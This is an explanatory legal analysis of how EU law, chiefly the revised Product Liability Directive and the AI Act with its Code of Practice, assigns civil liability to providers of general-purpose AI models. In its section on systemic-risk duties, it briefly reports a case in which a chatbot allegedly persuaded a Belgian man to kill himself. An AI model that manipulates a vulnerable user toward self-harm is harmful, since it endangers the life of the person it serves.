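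Under the mixed framework, the kind of liability would have depended on whether a system harms some people even when it works properly. Hacker called medical AI and autonomous vehicles "illegitimate-harm" models because they should not hurt anyone. He called credit scoring and recruitment software "legitimate-harm" models because they necessarily reject some applicants. Strict liability for every rejection would make this software impossible to sell, even if it made no mistakes. In his 2023 paper, Hacker reserved strict liability for high-risk illegitimate-harm systems and proposed rebuttable presumptions for legitimate-harm ones.

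A general-purpose model does not belong permanently in either group, because the same model can suggest diagnoses and rank job applicants. Strict liability would therefore have had to depend on how the model was used, much as Hacker had argued in 2023, and the companies that chose that use would have been more natural defendants than the model provider.

In the study, Hacker weighed simpler compensation and better incentives for safety against the risk that companies would develop less AI, face more vexatious lawsuits and withhold useful products. Small firms could be hit hardest. MediaLaws complains that he didn't explain how to balance these benefits and risks. The complaint is largely fair. The distinction between legitimate and illegitimate harm narrows the use of strict liability, and his 2023 paper would have spared small firms strict liability by applying presumptions to them instead.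 But neither idea provides the cost-benefit estimate that he found missing from the Commission's work.

Noerr thought that California's Senate Bill 1047 had revived interest in strict liability for AI developers. The bill was a weak example of strict liability, because the version that the legislature passed in August 2024 relied mainly on a duty of reasonable care. The governor vetoed the bill ten days after Hacker's study appeared.

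Hacker proposed a stricter rule for systems that the AI Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Under strict liability, a victim would have to prove only that the use of the system caused her damage. His alternative was to presume both fault and its link to the AI's output, and not let the defendant rebut either presumption. This is probably the easiest of his proposals to justify, since nobody has a legitimate interest in selling a prohibited system cheaply. It would rarely have affected model providers, because a different company usually turns the general-purpose model into a social scoring system.

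### Sharing the bill along the chain

Hacker wanted EU rules on recourse because national laws divide liability between companies in different ways. He set out three options, which lawmakers could have combined. Suppose a court orders the start-up behind the medication app to pay the user €60,000, and the American company is also liable for the harm.

Under the first option, the court would presume that each company bears an equal share. The start-up could recover €30,000 from the American company, or €20,000 if a pharmacy were also liable. LexBlog describes this presumption as applying to each "liable entity" that contributed to the damage, so it would not by itself have made a model provider liable. But the start-up would not have had to prove how much of the error came from a model it could not inspect.

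The second option was to exempt small and medium-sized firms from liability. This would help small integrators, but if the exemption covered the victim's own claim, she might be able to sue only the American company, and she would receive nothing if she could not prove that company's fault. An exemption that covered only claims between the companies would protect small firms without putting victims at this risk.

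The third option would have banned contract terms that remove or significantly restrict a downstream company's right of recourse. Under this ban, the American company could not have used its API terms to make the start-up bear the whole €60,000. According to Linklaters, Hacker also suggested that the Commission draft model contract terms on AI liability, as it was due to do for data sharing.

Later research gives some support to his concern. In *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) again called for clear rules on who is liable. They held a workshop and interviewed 15 people or groups from companies and civil society, and companies said they struggled to assign responsibilities along the AI value chain. The sample was small and the interviews were about complying with the AI Act, so they are evidence of confusion among companies but not of how often victims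 go without compensation.

### Why a regulation met resistance

Hacker preferred a regulation because it would spare developers and victims a patchwork of national rules. The EU had already moved from directives to regulations in product safety, and he suggested doing the same with the PLD. For general-purpose models, a regulation could also have created a uniform presumption based on Article 55, which already applies in the same words across the EU. This would have reduced the influence of national differences in the standard of care.

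Many governments were not convinced they needed even a directive. Linklaters called a regulation and strict liability "extremely far-reaching and controversial" because they interfered deeply with national liability systems. The proposal became harder for governments to accept when the Council adopted the revised PLD as a directive three weeks after the study appeared, because they would have had to reopen a law they had only just agreed.

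MediaLaws, citing the news service MLex, reports that France, Italy and Denmark repeated their objections to the AILD at a meeting on 11 November 2024. Governments complained that the text was too complex for victims, and there were calls to withdraw it. Hacker's plan would have removed some obstacles for victims, but it added another risk category and more special presumptions, so it did less to reduce complexity than the presidency's shorter draft. According to LexBlog, governments also showed interest in a Dutch request for workshops on how national tort law already handled AI.

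The Legal Affairs Committee continued to pursue EU liability rules after the Commission announced the withdrawal. In July 2025 it received another study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), which recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator.

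## Is a model provider a manufacturer under the new product liability law?

A model provider is probably a manufacturer in most cases. The PLD does not mention general-purpose models, but it covers software, and whoever develops a product is its manufacturer. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model makes a finished product, while one that supplies a model for someone else's app most likely makes a component. In the second case, an injured user can sue both the model provider and the app's developer without proving that either was careless. The user must still show that the model was defective, and the provider can argue that a wrong answer is only information, which the PLD does not cover.

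### Product, component or related service

The AILD applied to AI systems, so its reach depended on whether a bare model counted as one. The PLD mostly avoids this problem because Article 4 includes "software" in the definition of a product. Recital 13 lists operating systems, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples, and treats software developers, "including AI system providers", as manufacturers. The word "including" makes those providers one example of software developers. A model provider would therefore have a weak argument that the legislators, who knew the AI Act's distinction between models and systems, excluded it by naming only the providers of systems.

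It is less certain that a language model counts as software, because it consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that a company adjusts during training, and a file of numbers can look more like data than a program. Recital 13 excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and "the mere source code of software". But people read an e-book for its content, whereas a computer runs weights to produce output, and the recital describes software as something that can cause damage "through its execution". Offering the model through an API removes most of the remaining doubt, because the American company then runs the weights and the surrounding software itself, and software is a product even if customers reach it only through the cloud. No court has yet decided the point under the PLD, because the new rules apply only from December 2026.

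A model behind an API might also be a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. For example, the medication app can't answer anything if the American company's servers go down. The label usually makes no difference, because the PLD's definition of a component includes both software and related services.

The distinction between a product and a service could matter if the app lets users connect a model of their choice. The start-up does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands, so it would not be liable for the model. Under recital 36, the user could then sue the model provider only if the model is itself a product. The provider would therefore have good reason to call its API a service, and the user would respond that cloud software is a product.

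### When both companies are liable

Under Article 8, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, the maker of the finished product integrated it or agreed to its integration, and the component made the finished product defective. The start-up chose the model and connected its app to it, so the integration condition is easy to meet. The start-up is liable for defects in the model as well as for its own mistakes.

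If both companies are liable, the user can demand the full amount from either of them, which helps her if the start-up has no money. How the companies then share the cost depends on national law and their contract. A mistake by the start-up doesn't reduce what the American company owes her, because Article 13 rules out reductions for a third party's contribution to the damage. But a court might award her less, or nothing, if her own carelessness contributed, for example if she ignored a clear warning in the package leaflet.

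Anyone who puts their own name on a product as its manufacturer is liable as one, so the start-up can't avoid this liability by saying that it only resold another company's model.

### Control over a hosted model

Product liability law has traditionally judged a product as it was when it left the factory. The PLD keeps this starting point but makes an exception for manufacturers that retain control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates. It also has control if it integrates a component or changes the product, or agrees to someone else doing so. The definition in the Commission's 2022 proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* reproduces, covered only integrations and changes that the manufacturer authorised. Lawmakers later added the ability to supply updates, which matters a great deal for models because the American company can retrain or replace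 the model on its own servers at any time.

Suppose the company releases a model in 2027, regulators warn in 2028 of a newly discovered interaction between two common medicines, and the model continues to call the combination safe. The company can't defend itself by saying this was the accepted view in 2027, because the relevant moment is when the product leaves its control, and a hosted model may not leave its control until the company shuts it down. Article 11(2) also removes the defence that a defect arose after release if the cause was software under the manufacturer's control or the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety". Recital 51 discusses missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, so the company might argue that outdated medical knowledge is different, but the article's wording is broader.

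Control also creates risks for the start-up. If the American company replaces the model with a cheaper one that makes more mistakes, the start-up is still liable for the component it agreed to use, even if nobody told it about the change.

The position is less clear for a model that customers download, because its developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. Read literally, the "ability to supply software updates" would mean that almost every developer still in business has control. Recital 51 limits the consequences by excusing a manufacturer when the product's owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied. A developer that publishes a fix is therefore in a much better position than one that knows of a dangerous fault and does nothing.

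### When is a model defective?

A wrong answer doesn't by itself prove a defect. All language models make mistakes, and the test is how much safety the public at large may expect. A court would probably consider how often the model fails on similar questions, how dangerous the failures are and how the company presented the model.

The public may expect different things from the app and from the model inside it. The start-up sells the app as a source of advice on medicines, so people may expect it to recognise a dangerous combination. The American company may have sold its model as a general tool and promised nothing about medicine. The app can therefore be defective even if the model is not, in which case only the start-up is liable. I expect the main dispute in many claims against model providers to be about what the public may expect from the model, because a general-purpose model has no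 intended use that determines how accurate it must be.

The user's best answer is that courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and people obviously ask general-purpose models about their health. Foreseeable use even includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", so banning medical questions in the terms of service would not be enough to protect the company. Nor would a notice that answers may be wrong, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The company would be better protected if its model declined such questions or referred people to a pharmacist.

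Under Recital 32, a company that builds a product capable of behaving unpredictably stays liable for the harm this causes, which also helps claimants. The recital deals with products that learn or acquire features after release, but its reasoning fits language models fairly well, since their developers cannot predict every output.

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, so claimants can't prove a defect just by showing that this year's model answers correctly where last year's did not. But a judgment against one version of a model could help later claimants. Courts may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. All customers of a given version normally use the same weights, which would support treating them as one series. The provider would reply that each integrator's instructions and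 settings change how the model behaves.

The PLD also helps claimants with proof, including through presumptions for technically complex cases and for breaches of mandatory safety rules.

### Is a wrong answer only information?

The defence based on information comes from a case about the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung, which published inaccurate health advice about using a plant. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), held that the article did not make the newspaper a defective product, so the publisher was not strictly liable.

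*Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), by the barristers' chambers 2TG, explains that the Court regarded the advice as a service and looked for a defect in characteristics inherent to the newspaper itself. The case note *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered* describes the advice as "unrelated to the printed newspaper". The Court was applying the 1985 directive, but recital 13 of the PLD still excludes information.

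The medication app's user also read bad health advice, followed it and was injured, but the app's fault is much more like an inherent characteristic of the product. A mistake in an article is unrelated to the paper and ink, whereas the app's software produces the answer when it runs, and that answer may be wrong because of how the American company trained the model.

Some of the directive's examples support the user. Traffic data is information, yet recital 17 treats a continuous supply of it to a navigation system as a component. A smoke alarm can be defective even though its failure harms people only by not warning them of a fire. An app for avoiding dangerous combinations of medicines has a similar purpose. The exclusion of information also appears only in a recital, which guides interpretation but does not bind like an article. Section 2 of the German bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf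 eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), defines products without excluding information.

The Krone argument should therefore fail when a model generates the harmful answer, though the Court of Justice may well have to decide this. The argument would be stronger if the app had only displayed a page from a medical handbook that contained the error. It would be irrelevant if the software had acted on its own, for example by setting the wrong dose on an insulin pump.

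### The main defences

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The start-up's written instructions for the model are part of the app's design, so the American company has a good defence if the start-up told the model to keep answers short and leave out warnings. The company may also have one if the start-up disconnected the model from a database of drug interactions.

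The defence is much weaker if the model gives the same dangerous answer without the start-up's instructions. Either side could test this by asking the model the same question directly, if the company has kept the version the app used. The PLD does not specify what happens when the model and the app's design both contributed to the defect. Since the company has to prove the defence, a court that cannot separate the two causes should reject it.

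A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This will rarely help a company that sells API access in Europe. Any supply for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity counts, even if it is free, so a commercial company's free chatbot is on the market. The defence is more relevant to models that a company is still testing.

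Finally, a manufacturer can argue that the defect was undiscoverable at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't excuse itself by saying it hadn't read the research. The outcome depends largely on how a court describes the defect. Everyone in the industry knows that language models invent plausible but false answers. The defence should fail if the defect is a tendency to give such answers about medicines, because ordinary testing would reveal it. The company has a better chance if the defect is a strange reaction to one rare combination of words.

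For a hosted model, the relevant period lasts as long as the company controls the model. Once researchers publish a new weakness, the company can no longer claim the weakness was undiscoverable, and continuing to serve the model unchanged becomes risky.

### When fine-tuning creates a new manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. If product safety law sets no threshold for what is substantial, Article 4(18) requires two things:

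- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Recital 39 reads as if either kind of change could be enough, but the binding article requires both.

*Produkthaftung und KI*, in the trade publication Computer Weekly, suggests that training an AI on one's own data could well count as a substantial modification. It sometimes could, but fine-tuning a model to answer in a friendlier tone hardly creates a new hazard. Removing a model's safeguards against dangerous medical advice is much more likely to qualify.

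The foresight condition fits general-purpose models badly, because developers expect customers to adapt them. If the developer's risk assessment discussed medical fine-tuning, adapting the model for medical use may not be a substantial modification. A developer that thinks carefully about possible adaptations could find it harder to shift responsibility to the company that adapts the model. Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether the developer foresaw the particular change in performance, not just the general field of use.

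It is also unclear when a provider has consented to a modification. Many providers offer fine-tuning as a paid service on their own servers. Because they have consented to the modification, it stays within their control, and they remain exposed to claims over defects it introduces. A developer that publishes weights under a licence allowing anyone to change them has arguably consented to every modification too, which would make it responsible for the work of strangers. That result seems unlikely. Recital 18 says that providing a technical possibility is not consent, but that passage concerns connecting components, not changing the product. The question will matter in Germany, where the federal government's bill treats the modifier as the manufacturer only if it acted without the original manufacturer's consent ("ohne Einverständnis").

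The original developer of a model can still be liable when another company becomes a manufacturer by fine-tuning it. The developer can argue that the defect did not exist when it released the model, but this argument fails if the original model already gave the same dangerous answer. The company that fine-tuned the model has a defence if the damage relates to a part it did not modify. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and an old engine, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so it may be impossible to identify an unaffected part.

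### Open models

The PLD does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt. If a start-up builds an app on that model, the start-up, not the university, is liable for the model's defects.

Offering a model as a free download is not enough to qualify a company for the open-source exemption. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether a company qualifies if it gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services. Under Recital 14, putting software on an open repository does not count as making it available on the market unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity, but the recital does not settle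 whether this kind of giveaway is a commercial activity. A free release that forms part of a company's sales strategy looks commercial to me, but a court could disagree.

Some models that companies call "open" may not be open-source software. The recital describes software whose source code is openly shared and which users can freely use, modify and redistribute. A model may not meet this description if its licence forbids certain uses or if its weights are released without the code used to train it.

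The way the start-up builds its app therefore affects whom the user can sue:

| How the start-up gets its model | Can the user also sue the model's developer under the PLD? |
|---|---|
| Buys access through an API | Yes, if the model was defective and made the app defective |
| Downloads a commercial model and substantially modifies it without the developer's consent | Probably only for a defect that the original model already had |
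| Uses a non-commercial open-source model | No |

### What victims can recover

Under the PLD, people but not companies can claim compensation for death, injury and damage to property or data. Psychological harm counts only if a medical professional recognises and certifies it and it affects the victim's general state of health. Someone who develops a serious anxiety disorder after weeks of conversations with a chatbot could have a claim, but merely being upset by the conversations would not be enough.

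The medication user can recover her medical costs and lost income. A health insurer that paid her hospital bill could also pursue the American company if national law or a contract transfers her claim to it, because Article 5 allows claims by anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) points out that the PLD also removes the old €500 threshold for property damage. Member states may not cap a company's liability.

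The rules on data will matter as models begin to operate people's computers. If a model deletes a family's only copies of its photographs, the family can claim for the financial loss, including the cost of recovering them. If the family can restore everything from a free backup, it may have lost nothing that the PLD compensates. A freelance designer who uses her laptop for both work and private life could claim for the laptop if faulty software destroyed it, but not for files she used for work, even if she also used them privately.

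Victims generally have three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Models released before December 2026

The PLD originally applied to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to "after 8 December 2026", and the correction appeared in the Official Journal as *Corrección de errores de la Directiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2026) on 7 May. The new rules therefore cover products released on 9 December. Under the original wording, neither directive would have covered them, because the old one continues to apply only to products released before that day.

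The date is hard to apply to a hosted model. Suppose the American company released its model in September 2026 and still sells access in 2028. A product reaches the market when a company first makes it available in the EU, which suggests that the old directive would still govern this model, even for customers who sign up later. Claimants would then still face uncertainty about whether software is a product.

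The case is harder if a start-up launches a new app on the old model in 2027. The new rules clearly cover the app, but the American company could argue that its component reached the market earlier and so stays under the old rules. The user would answer that she is suing over a defective app, and that Article 8 makes the maker of a component liable for defects in the finished product. Her reading is more convincing because the alternative would apply two laws to one defective app, but the PLD does not explicitly settle the question.

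Updates can also bring an older product under the new rules. Jones Day says in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that "any substantial modification or update" may have this effect, which is too broad if it includes ordinary updates. Under recital 40, only a substantial modification makes a product count as newly available, whether it comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning. A small correction would leave the September model under the old directive, while a new version with different abilities and new risks would fall under the PLD. Because providers replace their models often, the problem should shrink within a few years.

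### National laws in December 2026

Many member states were late in transposing the directive. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished in late summer 2026. Twelve others had prepared draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), parliament changed only the provision on disclosing evidence in the government's draft, so the German rules on software, components and modification are the same as in the draft. The change allows courts to order disclosure from companies that are not parties to the case, which could include a model provider when the user sues only the start-up.

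For model providers, the most important difference between countries is the defence for undiscoverable defects. Member states can depart from it, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it, except for genetic engineering products. If a model develops a dangerous fault that nobody could have detected, its provider could be liable to a user in Finland but not to one in Germany. Finland and Sweden may also make it easier to use the presumptions for complex cases.

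Five days before the December deadline, the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Such a delay can harm victims, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. If the medication user lived in Vienna and Austria had not changed its law, she could not rely on the PLD directly against the American company. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the PLD as far as that law's wording allowed. If that failed, she might have to seek compensation from the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

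## Does breaking the AI Act's model rules count as fault?

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so someone harmed by a model provider's breach would have to rely on that breach in a claim under national tort law or the PLD. A French court would probably treat almost any breach as fault. German and Dutch courts would first ask whether lawmakers wrote the rule to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, and for several of the model rules the answer is probably no.

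### What the Act and the Code require

Article 53 binds every provider of a general-purpose model. The official text, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces, requires a provider to:

- document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and show this on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises models
- give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act
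- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four more duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

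The 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes these broad duties more specific. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, such as ten days after learning of a death, and agree to give copyright holders a contact for complaints.

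According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires signatories to decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who provides assurance. Records of those decisions could help a claimant show that a particular manager knew about a danger and did nothing.

The Code goes further than the Act in some places. Article 55 of the Act requires testing but does not mention external experts, although Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use them for testing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The commitment to use external experts is in the Code, which allows exceptions. A provider that skips an external test may therefore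 have failed to keep its commitment under the Code without breaking the law, and a claimant would still have to show that the company's own testing fell short of Article 55.

### Whom does each duty protect?

The AILD's test, in the wording EU Monitor reproduces, was whether a duty was "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The test is still useful after the AILD's withdrawal because German and Dutch law have a similar one.

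The test for the presumption was strict. In an example from the European Commission's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022), a provider that failed to file required documents with an authority would not have faced the presumption in a claim for physical injury. The same reasoning would rule out the presumption in most injury claims based on the model rules about paperwork.

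| Duty | Who benefits most directly | Damage that could meet the AILD's test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Regulators | Probably none |
| Information for integrators | Integrators | The integrator's own losses; arguably injuries to its users |
| Copyright policy | Authors and other rightholders | Infringement of their rights |
| Training summary | Rightholders | Perhaps losses from being unable to enforce those rights |
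| Model evaluation | The public | Arguably harm from a systemic risk that the tests had to cover |
| Mitigation of systemic risk | The public | Arguably harm from a systemic risk that the provider had to reduce |
| Incident reporting | Regulators, and later the public | Probably none |
| Cybersecurity | The provider and the public | Arguably harm that criminals cause with a stolen model |

The copyright duties have the clearest beneficiaries. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* explains that the Commission's template for training summaries is meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights. But an author whose book a company copied unlawfully can already sue under copyright law, so she gains little from a second claim, and the duties don't help the user of the medication app.

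The user might do better with the duty to inform integrators. Suppose the American company's tests showed that its model often missed dangerous combinations of medicines, and the company left this out of the information it gave the start-up. This duty most obviously benefits the start-up, and Article 89 of the Act lets integrators complain to the AI Office about a model provider. The user would argue that an integrator needs to know a model's limits mainly so that it can protect the people who use its product. This reading is sensible, but the word "directly" counts against it, because the information protects her only if the start-up acts on it.

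The duties on systemic risk are harder to classify. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which are ultimately interests of individuals. The AILD proposal also described the Act's requirements as "intended to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights", according to EU Monitor's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022). But a systemic risk must be able to spread at scale, and the mitigation duty concerns risks "at Union level". A provider would argue that lawmakers meant these duties to address large disasters, not harm to one patient from the wrong tablets.

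Most everyday victims face an earlier problem, because the provider may not have broken Article 55 at all. Drug interactions are not among the Code's four named risks, so a company that never tested for them has probably met its duties on systemic risk. Even a death may fall outside the categories. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, describes a Belgian man who killed himself after a chatbot convinced him to do so to reduce his carbon footprint. The Code's harmful manipulation category concerns the targeting of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so one vulnerable user's conversations probably would not qualify.

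The harm fits the purpose of Article 55 much better when it is of a kind the Code names. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies because her treatment is delayed, and the provider never assessed whether the model could help with such an attack. Her family could plausibly argue that Article 55 exists to prevent this kind of harm.

### When EU rules support private claims

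The Court of Justice has decided several cases about whether people can base civil claims on EU rules that public authorities enforce, but the decisions support different answers.

In *Muñoz* (C-253/00, 2002), a Spanish grape grower sued English fruit companies for selling grapes without the correct variety name, in breach of an EU regulation on quality standards. Public inspectors enforced the regulation, but the Court held that a trader must also be able to enforce it against a competitor in civil proceedings, because private claims supplement the inspectors' work and make the rules more effective. The AI Act is also a regulation that public authorities enforce, so the case helps claimants. But the Court did not say that everyone harmed by a breach can claim damages. An injured patient is less like the grower than a rival model provider that has paid for proper testing, because the rival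 is also a competitor of the company in breach.

*Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017) is closer to a personal injury claim but less helpful to claimants. Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants that a French manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone. She sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The Court accepted that the EU directive on medical devices aimed to protect patients, but held that this aim did not by itself give them a right to compensation from the certifier. It left the conditions of liability to national law, which can help claimants. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in another implant case that the certification rules did protect patients, so a certifier could be liable.

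In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21, 2023), the buyer of a used diesel car complained that its software reduced the cleaning of exhaust gas at certain outside temperatures. German courts had refused to let buyers sue a merely negligent manufacturer for breaking emissions rules. But the Court of Justice held that these rules protect the individual buyer as well as the environment, partly because the manufacturer must give the buyer a certificate that the car meets EU law. Member states therefore have to provide compensation if an illegal device has caused the buyer damage. Three months later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice changed its position and allowed buyers to recover between 5% and 15% of the purchase price.

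Of these cases, *Mercedes-Benz* most helps someone suing a model provider, because it shows that a rule with a public purpose can also protect individuals. But a model provider issues no certificate to the people who use its model. The nearest equivalent is the information the provider must give integrators, so the start-up could rely on the ruling more easily than the app's user could.

Providers would probably respond by citing a case on air pollution, *Ministre de la Transition écologique* (C-61/21, 2022). A resident of the Paris area claimed damages from the French state because polluted air had harmed his health. The Court held that the EU's air quality limits protect human health in general and do not give individuals rights that could support such a claim. The case concerned a state, not a company, but "public health" in the definition of systemic risk is closer to the interest in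 clean air than to a buyer's interest in a lawful car.

When the AI Act's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission said that individuals could enforce the rules directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That ban has an obvious victim, the person in the image, so the statement is weak evidence of how a court would treat Articles 53 and 55.

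### Germany, France and the Netherlands

Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes anyone who culpably breaks a protective statute liable for the resulting damage. An EU regulation can be a protective statute. Courts ask whether lawmakers intended the rule to protect individuals, whether the claimant is one of them, and whether she suffered the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent. Protecting individuals need not be the rule's main purpose, but an incidental benefit to them is not enough.

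On this test, the duty to inform integrators probably protects integrators. If the American company hid a serious weakness and the start-up had to withdraw its app, the start-up could claim its financial losses, which ordinary German negligence law mostly does not cover. Courts could decide either way on whether Article 55 meets the test. A claim based on the cybersecurity duty may have some chance, even if a criminal directly causes the harm. German courts have held that the duty to secure a parked car against unauthorised use protects people whom a thief then injures, and a company that fails to secure a dangerous model is in a comparable position.

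The app's user suffered a physical injury, so she doesn't need a protective statute. Section 823(1) already covers carelessly caused injuries to life, body and health, and a court can use the AI Act as evidence of what a careful model provider does. Her lawyer would still cite a breach of Article 53 or 55, but would not have to prove that the article was meant to protect people like her. The protective-statute rule matters most to people and businesses that lost only money.

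French law is simpler for claimants. Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone who causes damage to another through fault to repair it, and breaking a legal duty is normally a fault. Courts do not generally ask whether the duty was meant to protect that claimant from that harm. A provider that never published its training summary would therefore be at fault, even in a case about medicines, but the user would still lose because the missing summary did not cause her injury. French lawyers would argue about causation in most cases where German lawyers would argue about a rule's purpose.

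Dutch law treats the breach of a statutory duty as unlawful, but Article 6:163 of the Civil Code excludes compensation if the duty does not protect against the damage the claimant suffered. The Dutch Supreme Court applied this strictly in 2004 after a barge that inspectors should not have approved sank and damaged other people's property. It held that the inspection rules served safe shipping in general and did not protect the property owners' individual financial interests. A provider could similarly argue that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk protect the public in general and not the individual interests of claimants.

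A Dutch claimant has a second argument, however. Even if a rule does not protect her, a court can treat its breach as a sign that the defendant also broke its unwritten duty of care towards her. If a provider skipped a required safety test and this exposed users to an obvious danger, the breach could therefore still support a finding of fault.

### Could a breach make the model defective?

A breach of the AI Act might also help a claimant prove a defect under the PLD. According to the European Parliament, a court must presume a defect if the product does not comply with mandatory product safety requirements "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". The claimant must again show what the rule is for, but the PLD's wording omits the AILD's "directly". The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

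Article 55's duties are mandatory and deal with safety, so there is a reasonable case that they count as mandatory product safety requirements. In an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the AI Act "product legislation". The European Commission says the Act aims to ensure that general-purpose models are "safe and trustworthy".

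The provider's best reply is that the Act's rules for general-purpose models govern the company's conduct, whereas the PLD's presumption applies when the *product* fails to comply. The Act's chapter on high-risk systems has a section called "Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems" and a separate section on companies' obligations, but its chapter on general-purpose models contains only obligations. A company that keeps poor records or reports an incident late has broken a rule about its own conduct, and its model may still be safe.

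This reply works well for the duties on documentation, copyright policy, training summaries and incident reporting. It also has some force for the duty to evaluate the model, because a model that nobody tested properly is not necessarily dangerous. It is weakest for the duty to mitigate systemic risks. If a provider had to add a safeguard against cyberattacks and released the model without it, the product lacks something the law required. A court should then be willing to presume a defect if the missing safeguard caused the damage.

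Bertuzzi suggests that a provider might also face the presumption if it fails to disclose a model's relevant limitations to integrators. This is plausible, since safety law often treats missing instructions and warnings as a safety problem. But this information goes to the start-up rather than the public, and the Act requires it partly for regulatory reasons. The user might do better to treat the failure to disclose as ordinary evidence of a defect. Under the PLD, courts must consider relevant safety requirements and the way a manufacturer presents its product, even when no presumption applies.

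Bertuzzi also expected defects to be much easier to prove in applications than in models, because the Act regulates high-risk applications more strictly. Lawmakers have since delayed those rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until the rules apply, a claimant cannot rely on a breach of them, although older safety laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

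### What does following the Code prove?

Following the Code carries less weight with the Commission than following a harmonised European standard, which creates a formal presumption of conformity. Neither gives the provider immunity in a civil court, because a provider can comply with a regulator's rules and still fail to take reasonable care.

German courts treat industry standards similarly. Following a standard is good evidence of care, but a company must do more if it knows of a danger the standard does not cover. If the American company's own tests showed that its model gave fatal advice about a common medicine, it could not defend itself by saying the Code doesn't mention medicines. It would be better protected if it had carried out every assessment in the Code and the harm came from a cyberattack.

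Under the PLD, the Code would matter less, because being careful is not a defence. Manufacturers have a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but the Code is voluntary, so a provider could hardly argue that the law required it to build the model that way.

Breaking the Code doesn't prove fault either, since a provider can comply with the Act in other ways, but a signatory's broken commitment could still be used against it. Soares reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed, have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to introduce new safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. If one of them failed to do so after an incident and a similar one then injured someone, the claimant could use the promise as evidence of what the company considered reasonable. Meta didn't sign and made no such promise. Refusing to sign may therefore slightly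 improve a company's position in court, although the company has to explain its methods to the Commission in more detail.

### Enforcement since August 2026

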